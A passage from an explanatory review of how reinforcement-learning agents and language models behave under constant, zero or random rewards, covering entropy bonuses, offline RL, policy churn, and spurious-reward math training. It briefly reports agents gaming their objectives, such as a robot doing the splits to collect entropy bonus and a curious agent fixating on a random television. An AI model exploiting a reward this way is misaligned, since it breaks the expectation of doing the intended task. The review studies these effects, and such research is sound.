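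Yu and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The robot earned reward for moving forward and lost 100 if it fell. Partway through training with SAC, the robot did the splits and stayed where it was. Because it didn't fall, its episodes ran to the time limit and it collected an entropy bonus at every step. They fixed the problem by keeping the one-step entropy cost and dropping future entropy from the value estimates. Subtracting the average entropy bonus also helped.

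With continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the entropy bonus can be negative. The entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width, so for a width of 0.5 it is about −0.69. Each step then lowers the agent's return, and the agent does better by ending the episode early. Expressing the same forces in different units changes the width and can change the sign, so an agent with zero reward and a bonus for future entropy might prolong its episodes or cut them short depending on the engineer's choice of units.

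### The maximum occupancy principle

Some researchers have built agents whose only objective is entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, according to which the goal of behaviour is to take as wide a variety of paths as possible through actions and situations. Their agent maximises the discounted sum of

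α · (entropy of its actions) + β · (entropy of the situations that follow)

With α = 1, β = 0 and no discounting, this is the objective in the three-in-four example.

An entropy-maximising agent follows a random walk in open space with nothing to avoid, but it behaves differently when it can die. In one simulation, the agent moved through four rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step used a unit of energy, and the agent could no longer act once its energy ran out. An agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the space, and one that maximised food stayed near a single food source most of the time. The entropy-maximising agent visited all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went straight to food with little or no randomness, because it could make no more choices if it starved.

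In another simulation, an entropy-maximising mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often drew the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the unguarded food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a mouse that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive and took enough random actions that the two mice lived equally long on average. The survival-rewarded mouse went clockwise in up to 90% of its rotations. They made the same comparison using a cart with a pole hinged to it, where the episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. The survival-rewarded agent again varied its behaviour less, holding the pole nearly upright while the entropy-maximising agent swung it from side to side.

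In the largest test, which is also the closest to ordinary training, SAC trained a simulated four-legged robot with every reward set to zero, leaving only the entropy term. Each episode ended if the torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. A robot that received a reward of 1 per step for survival moved much less and was often stationary.

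When β is above zero, the agent also gets a bonus for randomness in its surroundings. In one example, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the formula doesn't include the pet's welfare, and a randomly moving machine would have had the same effect.

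*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that these agents appear goal-directed because they maximise entropy over long paths, which keeps them from taking the most random action at each moment. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't observe their full situation. These agents also alternated between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about their surroundings.

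The simulations show that an agent can behave purposefully without external reward, but the agent still has an objective, because entropy takes the place of reward in the same equations. The designers also chose what counts as death, how energy works and which actions exist. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call energy and terminal states critical to the interesting behaviour. They also prove that replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy turns the agent into a random walker that ignores terminal states.

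A deeper problem is that the result depends on how one counts actions. In the three-in-four example, suppose the designer replaces the single stop button with three buttons that all do the same thing. The possible outcomes are unchanged, but there are now six sequences of actions, three of which stop at once, so the agent stops half the time.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, had proposed a related idea in physics. For each state of a system, they consider all the paths that it could follow over a fixed period and compute the entropy of those paths. They then apply a force that pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy:

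F = T · ∇S

where S is the path entropy, ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. There is no reward and no learning.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the force moved a particle to the centre of a box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. They also modelled two puzzles from research on animal cognition. In the first, a large disc knocked a smaller one into a narrow tube, which released a third disc that the large one couldn't reach. In the second, two discs in separate compartments pulled together on the two ends of a string and brought an object within reach. They presented these results as tool use and social cooperation, and suggested that the results might lead to a general physical model of adaptive behaviour.

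Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the simpler results don't follow from the definition. If time advances in steps and the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is, so path entropy is the same for every starting state and the force is zero. Walls could make a difference if they absorbed the particle, but in the simulations it bounced off them elastically. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. This objection doesn't apply to the three-in-four example, because its two actions lead to different amounts of future randomness.

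The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*, partly because real particles don't obey such a force. The science writer Philip Ball defended it as a legitimate "what if" exercise. But Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, agreed with them about a promotional video in which Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, said its software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball found no evidence in the video for such claims.

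### Which terms language-model training uses

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for training from human feedback as the score from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, minus a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. If the reward model gave every response the same score, the best policy would be the reference model. Training that started from the reference model would not push the policy away from it, and a policy that had already moved away would drift back.

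A model can also be trained on KL terms alone. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains, partly with GRPO, and then combined them into one. According to the technical notes by jianyuh (2026), the combined model writes its own responses and minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten specialists, with no reward term. For a single token, the optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

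RLVR often omits the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, calls this common practice and reports that training remained stable without the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) justifies the omission on the grounds that a learned reward model has seen only data from the reference policy, a limitation that a program that checks answers doesn't have. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because its two graphics processors couldn't hold a second model in memory.

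*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty got worse during training when reward was sparse. That experiment trained small models from scratch, and the penalty, when used, kept them close to the recent version of the policy that had generated the training data. Under constant reward, a penalty of this kind slows the policy's movement but doesn't pull it back to where training began.

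In experiments with uninformative reward, it matters whether training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under coin-flip reward, the updates make the model drift at random, and the penalty opposes that drift. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't favour the original model over any other.

The effects of entropy bonuses are less settled. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how RLVR can drive a model's entropy very low, after which the model stops finding new lines of reasoning. Some researchers add an entropy bonus to prevent this, but *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) reports that the results are very sensitive to the bonus's weight and that responses tend to get longer. Too much entropy is also harmful. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) prints meaningless text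 sampled from a model whose entropy had exploded during training.

With constant reward, the best policy under a one-step entropy bonus would choose uniformly from the whole vocabulary at every step. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and one of them ended the response, the model would produce about 100,000 random tokens on average before stopping, unless it reached a length limit first. If the bonus also counted future entropy, the model would almost never stop before the limit.

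## What do game-playing and robot-control agents do without useful reward?

Offline reinforcement learning algorithms train an agent on a fixed record of the situations an earlier agent met, the actions it took, the rewards it received and what happened next. The new agent can't try actions of its own during training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard records with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. Agents trained on these records often did well at the original task, and some did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

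### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In some tasks, the agent had to move a simulated robot forward as fast as possible. The robots were the one-legged Hopper from the survival-bonus test, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

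The table gives average scores for ATAC, one of the five algorithms, and for behaviour cloning, which ignores reward and copies the recorded actions. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data come from everything an agent did while reaching that level. "Medium-expert" data combine data from a partly trained policy with data from an expert.

| Data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
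|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, the zero-reward agent stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 steps for the true-reward agent and 457 in the recordings. The negated-reward agent also stayed up for nearly 1,000 steps, which is harder to explain. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the agent stays up, and negating the reward turns that bonus into a penalty. An agent learning by its own trial and error would therefore have a reason to fall at once.

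### Pessimism and the shape of the data

Recorded data doesn't show what would have followed an action that nobody took. If a value network overestimates the value of such an action, the agent will choose it, and no new experience will correct the mistake. Many offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means treating anything outside the data as if it would turn out badly.

Suppose every recorded reward is zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and the algorithm assigns a value of −10 to leaving the data. It then estimates a return of −8.1 for an agent that leaves after two steps, about −1.2 for one that leaves after 20 steps, and 0 for one that never leaves. Because of this pessimism, the algorithm favors policies that stay within the data longer, even though the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

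Pessimism has to be stronger when the reward is negated. If every recorded step has a reward of −1 and staying within the data forever has a return of −10, the agent will stay only if it estimates that leaving has a return below −10.

Staying within the data requires planning ahead. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while those that reached the key could continue there forever. A cloning agent failed because it copied recorded actions one at a time, including some that led to places where the recordings ended. A pessimistic agent solved the task with any of the three wrong rewards, because going to the key was the way to stay within the data.

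This works only if the data favour good behaviour, which Li and colleagues say commonly happens in two ways. If the data come from an optimal policy, an agent can stay within them only by following that policy. In other datasets, longer recordings show better behaviour, perhaps because a robot's episode ends when it falls or because a supervisor stops dangerous attempts.

### What the theorem requires

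Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward if three conditions hold. The wrong rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the data must cover everything that an optimal policy would do, and the data must have what they call a positive bias. Data has this bias if every policy that stays within it and comes close to maximising the wrong reward also has a true return close to the best possible. With zero reward, the bias condition requires every policy that stays within the data to be nearly optimal.

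A further condition is that allowing a policy a tiny chance of leaving the data must not let it earn a much higher return under the wrong reward. The data must also cover the policy that earns the highest return under the wrong reward without leaving the data.

The proof relies on a pessimistic algorithm doing well under every reward function that agrees with the recorded numbers, including one with a very large penalty outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do badly under that reward function, so the learned policy can leave only rarely. As the dataset grows and the pessimism increases, the chance of leaving approaches zero, and the policy's shortfall in true return approaches the limit set by the data's bias.

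### Where the survival instinct failed

In HalfCheetah, no episode ends early, so survival doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. The robot can stay within the medium-expert data at any of the speeds recorded there. On that data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but less than 50 with each wrong one, which was worse than the cloning agent. On the expert data, where all the recorded behaviour was good, the wrong rewards did almost no harm.

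The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d were a problem for a similar reason. They contain many ways of staying upright, and the algorithms generally needed the true reward to find the better ones. This variety, which researchers usually want, made the agents more dependent on a correct reward.

The algorithm also mattered. CQL, another popular method, scored 81.4 on the medium Walker2d data with the true reward but 2.0 with zero reward. Li and colleagues prove that the required pessimism holds for a group of algorithms that includes ATAC but not CQL.

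They also tested 15 robot-arm tasks. For each task they recorded 110 attempts, 10 by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with added noise. Success ended an episode and was treated as a state the agent could stay in forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 88% of the time with zero reward and 82% with the true reward, compared with 58% for cloning. But on a drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded 35% of the time with zero reward and 72% with the true reward, while cloning succeeded 88% of the time.

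The agents had more information about the task than "zero reward" suggests. For most of the algorithms, Li and colleagues chose how pessimistic to make the agent by measuring trial agents on the true task, separately for each dataset and each kind of reward. The true reward therefore influenced the choice of settings, though it was never used in the learning updates.

Second, they removed the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. On Hopper data from a random policy, whose episodes averaged 22 steps, an agent trained with ATAC stayed up for 714 steps with zero reward and only 79 with the true reward. When they also removed the falls from the true-reward data, the 79 rose to 567. Removing the falls therefore accounted for most of the apparent advantage of zero reward on this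 dataset.

The experiments still show that an algorithm can score well on an offline benchmark without having learned from reward. Li and colleagues recommend testing with wrong rewards to measure how much the data contribute. They also warn that the same mechanism could preserve social biases in recorded decisions, even after someone corrects the rewards.

### The starting policy of an agent that gathers its own data

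Online agents collect data by acting, so they have no existing dataset to stay within. If the reward produces no updates, they keep the behaviour their initial weights gave them.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot-control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. The starting policy mattered more than they expected. Agents learned faster when their first actions were centred on zero, varied only moderately, and hardly depended on what the robot sensed. Using smaller initial weights in the policy network's last layer alone raised performance on Humanoid, a simulated human body, by 66%.

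These agents all had informative rewards, so the study measures how the starting policy affects later learning, but it also indicates what an untrained robot does. With the recommended last-layer weights, which are 100 times smaller than usual, the robot applies random forces centred on zero in nearly every situation. With larger weights, its average force varies between situations, depending on the network's arbitrary initial weights. An observer might mistake this for purposeful behaviour, though no reward has shaped it.

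### Policy churn

Agents that use deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, can change their preferred actions very quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changed in agents playing Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of situations. The team had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median answer was 1,000. At that rate, an agent would change its preferred action in each situation an average of about a million times over ten million updates.

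Much of this churn doesn't improve the policy. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations after performance had stopped improving. Schaul and colleagues attribute churn mainly to the combination of noisy updates and a network whose weights affect every situation at once. When they froze the rest of the network and trained only a linear layer, churn fell sharply.

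A learner's preferred action can change even when every action gives the same reward. Suppose two actions both give a reward of 1, their estimated values start at 0 and 0.01, and the learner updates them in turn with a step size of 0.1. The first action's value rises to 0.1, which puts it ahead. The second then rises to 0.109, the first to 0.19 and the second to about 0.198, so the preferred action changes after every update.

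The closest evidence about choices between equally good moves comes from Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball. While the ball is high, several moves are equally good because the paddle still has time to reach it. Schaul and colleagues found that, long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, changes in its preferred action (churn) were concentrated in these situations. They became less and less frequent where a wrong move would lose the ball.

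The Atari results show that equal value doesn't fully explain churn in large networks. When the team gave an agent three copies of every action, most changes in its preferred action were not between copies of the same one. The network may not have learned that the copies were equivalent.

Zero reward seems to reduce churn. In the game Freeway, two of three runs collapsed to a score of zero, and their preferred actions changed much less often than those of the successful run. This is probably because zero rewards and value estimates near zero leave little error to correct, so the updates are small. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that constant churn needs some source of noise in the updates.

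Churn also makes an agent explore. DQN agents usually take a few random actions, but on many games Schaul and colleagues could remove these without hurting performance much, because the agent's changing preferences led it to try different actions. When they also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, performance often collapsed. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the analysis to agents with separate value and policy networks, in which unintended changes in each network cause further changes in the other.

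### Losing the ability to learn

An agent that has received only zero reward for a long time can have a network that is harder to train than a new agent's, though the two agents may look alike. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) compares two networks that both output zero everywhere. One has zero weights in its last layer, and the other's internal units have all switched off. The first can learn something new quickly, but the second can't because updates barely reach its switched-off units.

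To measure this loss of capacity, Lyle and colleagues saved copies of Atari agents' networks at different stages of training, then trained each copy on an unrelated task, predicting the outputs of a random network. After 50,000 steps on the new task, copies saved later were on average modestly worse at it in most games.

The last hidden layer kept more independent features for telling situations apart in Pong, where points are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may play for a very long time without scoring. A network that only has to predict zero can do so without distinguishing one room from another. In the worst cases, the features for all situations became nearly identical.

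Such a collapse can delay learning after reward becomes available. In a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one agent's features collapsed early in training, and it learned the game only after they recovered. Across the harder Atari games, agents with few independent features scored less than half the human average, while those with many often, but not always, did better.

To try to prevent the collapse, Lyle and colleagues then added ten extra outputs to the network and trained them to stay close to a scaled-up copy of their initial values, which forced the network to keep some of its original features. In Montezuma's Revenge, a simple agent that had scored zero throughout training began to score, although it still explored only by taking occasional random actions. Its earlier failure was therefore partly due to the network, not just to a lack of exploration.

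Predicting arbitrary signals also helped another agent keep more features and score higher in Montezuma's Revenge. Alongside the game's reward, the agent had to predict several randomly generated quantities. These were unrelated to the game's goal but varied with the situation, so the network had to keep telling situations apart.

It is less clear how strongly this applies to larger networks. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, small networks got worse as they learned one random task after another, while large enough networks got better.

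### Zero collapse

An agent can also find reward and then lose it. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied an agent that bid in five auctions per episode against a rival that always bid 5. Any bid above 5 won, and winning was worth more than 5, so the most profitable bid was just above the rival's. If the agent bid below 5 in every auction, it won nothing and paid nothing, so its return was exactly zero.

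The agent started with bids around 10, which won but cost more than necessary. Training therefore pushed its bids down towards 5, where a slightly too large update could move most of them below the threshold. Losing bids return zero, and REINFORCE without a baseline leaves the policy unchanged after a batch of zero returns. Winning bids may then be so rare that the agent doesn't recover before training ends.

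With a fixed step size of 10⁻⁷, all three REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then collapsed to nearly zero reward. An actor-critic agent uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. At a step size of 10⁻⁸, all three of its runs also improved and then collapsed, and their reward stayed near zero until training ended after 500 rounds.

Unlike the maze agent that never finds the exit, these agents had already received informative rewards. The reward function stayed informative throughout, since it gave bids just above 5 a higher reward than losing bids. But the agents' behaviour changed, which changed the data they collected. In capacity loss, by contrast, useful rewards may arrive but the network has become slow to learn from them.

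With zero returns and no baseline, the policy stays where it is because losing bids produce no updates. If every return were 1 higher, the ranking of policies would be the same, but losing bids would produce noisy updates like those in the two-arm bandit, and the policy could drift, perhaps back above the threshold.

A learned baseline above zero can also keep the policy changing by making the agent less likely to repeat its losing bids. This can push bids up or down, so it doesn't reliably bring the agent back to winning.

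Kumar and colleagues tested several ways to prevent the collapse. When they limited the size of each update, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run. Changing the function that produced the network's outputs also prevented the collapse at some step sizes. However, when the policy started with ordinary random weights instead of bids centred on 10, most agents got zero reward throughout training.

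The actor-critic agent sometimes collapsed even with smaller updates and the new output function. Shortly before one collapse in the original set-up, the actual value of bids just above 5 was about 15 and that of losing bids was about 10, because the agent could still win later auctions. The critic's estimates were about −5 for the winning bids and 0 for the losing ones, which steered the agent towards losing.

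These results all come from one simulated auction, with three runs per setting and very small networks. The mechanism should be possible wherever good actions lie next to a large region with no reward, but Kumar and colleagues do not establish how common it is in other tasks.

### Curiosity without a game score

Some agents learn a lot without any reward from the task because their designers give them a different reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, without using the score. Each agent had a second network that predicted what would happen next, and the agent received a reward whenever the prediction was wrong. The agents' scores still rose in many games.

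This curiosity reward is informative because it depends on where the agent goes and what it does there. It often correlates with the game's score, since progress brings new scenes and dying returns the agent to the familiar start. Like the entropy-maximising agents described earlier, a curious agent has an objective even though the task supplies none.

Curiosity can also favour behaviour unrelated to progress. Burda and colleagues placed a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Because the agent could never predict the next picture, the television remained a source of reward and interfered with learning to reach the goal.

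## What happened when language models were trained on constant or random reward?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from pretraining, so updates that favour no answer on average can still change how well it performs. In the best-known example, from 2025, coin-flip rewards raised a model's mathematics score. A similarly puzzling result had appeared in machine translation in 2019.

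### A constant reward for translations

Neural translation systems generate a translation one token at a time. Engineers pretrain them on sentences paired with human translations. Some then add reinforcement learning, often with a reward based on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from the reward.

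They first simulated a single word choice. The policy was a softmax over 30,715 tokens with one preference per token, like the bandit policy but with far more arms, and its starting preferences came from a real translation model. Every token received a reward of 1. They applied one REINFORCE step to each of 10,000 such policies. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens rose far more often than it fell. They called this the peakiness effect.

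As in the two-arm bandit, the average update to the preferences is zero. Entropy can still fall on average because it is a curved function of the preferences.

For the full experiment, they pretrained a German-English system and then trained it further with REINFORCE. To compute the real reward for a word, they had the system finish the sentence 20 times from that point and averaged the BLEU scores. Training with this reward raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73. Training with a constant reward of 1 instead raised it to 30.72.

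If a translation always uses the most likely token, making that token more likely doesn't change the translation. But training with either reward also changed the rankings, so that slightly more of the words in the human translations ranked first and fewer ranked second.

Choshen and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that the real reward caused the system's gains. When they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, the system stopped learning, although a baseline should normally help. They also ran the simulation with an informative reward of 2 for a target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most likely token only if it had started second. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word was outside its top three about half the time.

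### Translation into a new domain

The real reward had improved the score by only 0.42 points, so a constant reward would have needed only a small gain to match it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that such gains are small when a model has already learned from the same kind of text, because it has little left to learn from a reward.

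They pretrained one German-English model on about 160,000 sentences from the IWSLT14 collection and another on 3.9 million sentences from WMT15. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on IWSLT14, so the first model stayed in its own domain and the second had to adapt to a new one. The models sampled one translation per sentence, and they ran each setting three times. The table gives average BLEU scores on IWSLT14 test sentences, using a search over five candidate translations at a time.

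| Training | Pretrained on IWSLT14 | Pretrained on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |

At the learning rate used in the other runs, constant reward made the WMT15 model worse during training, so the 20.35 in the table is its starting score. With a learning rate ten times smaller, constant reward produced an average gain of 0.09 points. The best version of policy gradient with a BLEU reward gained 4.5 points, and a related method that compared five translations per sentence gained 6.7.

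Constant reward also made the WMT15 model more certain of its top choices but less likely to choose the words in the human translation. It raised the average probability of the most likely token by 115%, compared with 89% for the BLEU reward. The average probability of the words in the human translation fell by about 12 percentage points under constant reward but rose by about 10 under the BLEU reward.

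With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE amounts to ordinary training on the model's own sampled translations, as if each were correct. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also trained directly on the model's own translations. The results were almost the same, with no gain at the higher learning rate and a gain of 0.1 points at the lower one.

The experiment by Choshen and colleagues is closest to the IWSLT14 column, since they used one collection for both stages. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found almost no benefit from constant reward there either. However, constant reward barely concentrated that model's output, raising the probability of the most likely token by only 1%, so this was a weak test of the peakiness effect. The two teams also used different models and learning rates. The evidence that constant reward concentrates a model's output is stronger than the evidence that it improves translations.

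### Five rewards for one mathematics model

Shao and colleagues released their mathematics study in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and published it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained for mathematics.

They trained it with GRPO on problems from the public DeepScaleR collection. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and the training code split these 1,024 responses into eight batches and made one update per batch. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. A run took about a day on eight GPUs.

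The main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. The model wrote one answer to each problem and scored 49.4% before training.

The team compared five rewards: the usual reward for correct answers, a majority-vote reward, and the format, wrong-label and random rewards described earlier. The majority-vote reward treated the model's most common answer out of 64 attempts as correct, even if it was wrong.

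| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 points | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The random reward raised the score more slowly than the others, and the model was still improving in the second half of the run. The format reward raised the score quickly, but the model then lost over a third of that gain. In a separate experiment, training on a single problem with its correct answer raised the score by 26.0 points. Large gains on this test therefore required very little information about mathematics, at least for this model.

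Shao and colleagues attributed the gain from random reward to clipping, a rule that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, although Chen and colleagues dispute this. Shao and colleagues rejected the explanation that random reward worked because many of the model's answers were already correct. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the unrewarded ones are too, and GRPO makes those less likely.

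### Changing the chance of reward

The team repeated the random-reward experiment with the chance of reward set to 70%, 50%, 30%, 0.1% and zero. At every setting above zero, the score fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points. The chance of reward affected how long this took but had little effect on the final score. At zero, the model didn't change.

Even a 0.1% chance of reward was enough. In a group of 16 responses, the probability that at least one earns a reward is about 1.6%, so with 64 groups per step, about one group per step produces an update. If one response in a group is rewarded, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26. The rewarded response's advantage is this large because of the division by the group's standard deviation. If the optimizer also rescales small gradients, as Adam does, updates based on one group in 64 can still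 move the weights considerably.

When the chance of reward is zero, all rewards are identical, so GRPO makes no update. The same would happen with a guaranteed reward of 1. In the translation studies, a constant reward of 1 did change the models, because no baseline cancelled it.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the 50% experiment with different random seeds and found consistent gains. Random drift alone should have made the model worse in some runs, so the consistency suggests that something was pushing the model in a particular direction.

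### Other models

The same training had very different effects on eight other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The spurious rewards (random, format and wrong-label) mostly left scores flat or lowered them for four Llama models from Meta and two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

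Model size also seemed to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the main model, took more than 100 steps to benefit from random reward and gained only 4.9 points on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that the updates can bring out, and that models in one family respond alike because they were pretrained on similar data. They didn't test either idea by changing the pretraining.

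Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the main model already trained with reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, including the correct one. Shao and colleagues think it had already learned most of what this kind of training could teach it.

Later work reproduced the Qwen result but suggests that it depends on the choice of prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with random reward on either the narrow set of prompts that Shao and colleagues used or a much broader one. With the narrow set, Qwen models could improve, but OLMo 3 got worse at GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. With the broad set, random reward made a model lose some of what it had learned across many subjects.

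One explanation is that random reward on a narrow set of prompts makes a model more certain of the responses it already tends to give, which helps if those responses are mostly right and hurts if they are mostly wrong. Constant reward similarly made the WMT15 translation model more certain, which made the right words less likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites another study in which random reward also improved non-Qwen models, so the contrast between Qwen and other families isn't absolute. The review treats the cause of the gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

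Nathan Lambert, one of the study's co-authors, wrote in Interconnects that academic experiments of this kind use far less computing power for reinforcement learning than leading companies do. He thinks small-scale training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, while larger-scale training can teach new ones. If so, the small difference in MATH-500 scores between random and correct rewards may be weak evidence about the effects of longer training.

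### Problems written after the models

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder competition with new problems every year. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 and 2025 editions, averaging eight attempts at each of the 30 problems. On the 2024 problems, correct-label rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, format rewards by 10.3, and wrong-label and random rewards by 10.2 each. A 10-point gain means solving about three more of the 30 problems.

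Most of this gain disappeared on the 2025 problems, which were written after the training data for every model in the study had been collected. The correct reward clearly outperformed the others there, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues caution that differences under about two points may not be meaningful on such a small test.

They suggested that the 2025 problems were less like Qwen's pretraining data, so there was less existing knowledge to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, meaning Qwen had already seen test problems during pretraining. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting score of 49.4%.

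Shao and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusions between versions of the paper. In June 2025 they proposed that the training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining". By February 2026 they were warning that random reward can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the conference version, they recommended that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include a spurious reward as a control.

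### Writing code without running it

Shao and colleagues read the model's answers to find out what had changed in it. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the program and then its prediction of what the program would print, a behavior the researchers call "code reasoning."

To find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in one problem, the model wrote a short program using the distance formula, followed by a supposed output of 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then worked out the exact answer, 3√13, in ordinary mathematical notation.

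The predicted output can also be wrong. The model wrote a conversion program when asked to write 999 in base six, but gave the program's output as 4323 instead of 4343. When the researchers changed the number to 1,000, it wrote a similar program and gave the correct answer. When they reworded the original question as a story about counting objects, it answered correctly without code. They inferred that the model had seen many solutions with code during pretraining, and that it used code when a question looked like those examples.

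This model's answers were right more often when they included code. The study's table gives an accuracy of 60.9% with code and 35.0% without. The text gives 28.0% for answers without code, which fits the overall score of 49.4% better.

During training, code became more common under every reward. With most rewards, the share of answers that used code reached about 90% within 15 steps. With random reward, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. With correct rewards, it rose quickly and then fell to 47% by step 150, but by then the model was scoring 78.2% and had become much better at solving problems in words.

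The team also compared the model's answers before and after 150 steps of training on random reward, grouping the 500 problems by whether each answer used code.

| Before → after | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words → code | 142 | 23.9% | 69.0% |
| Code → code | 268 | 61.2% | 57.8% |
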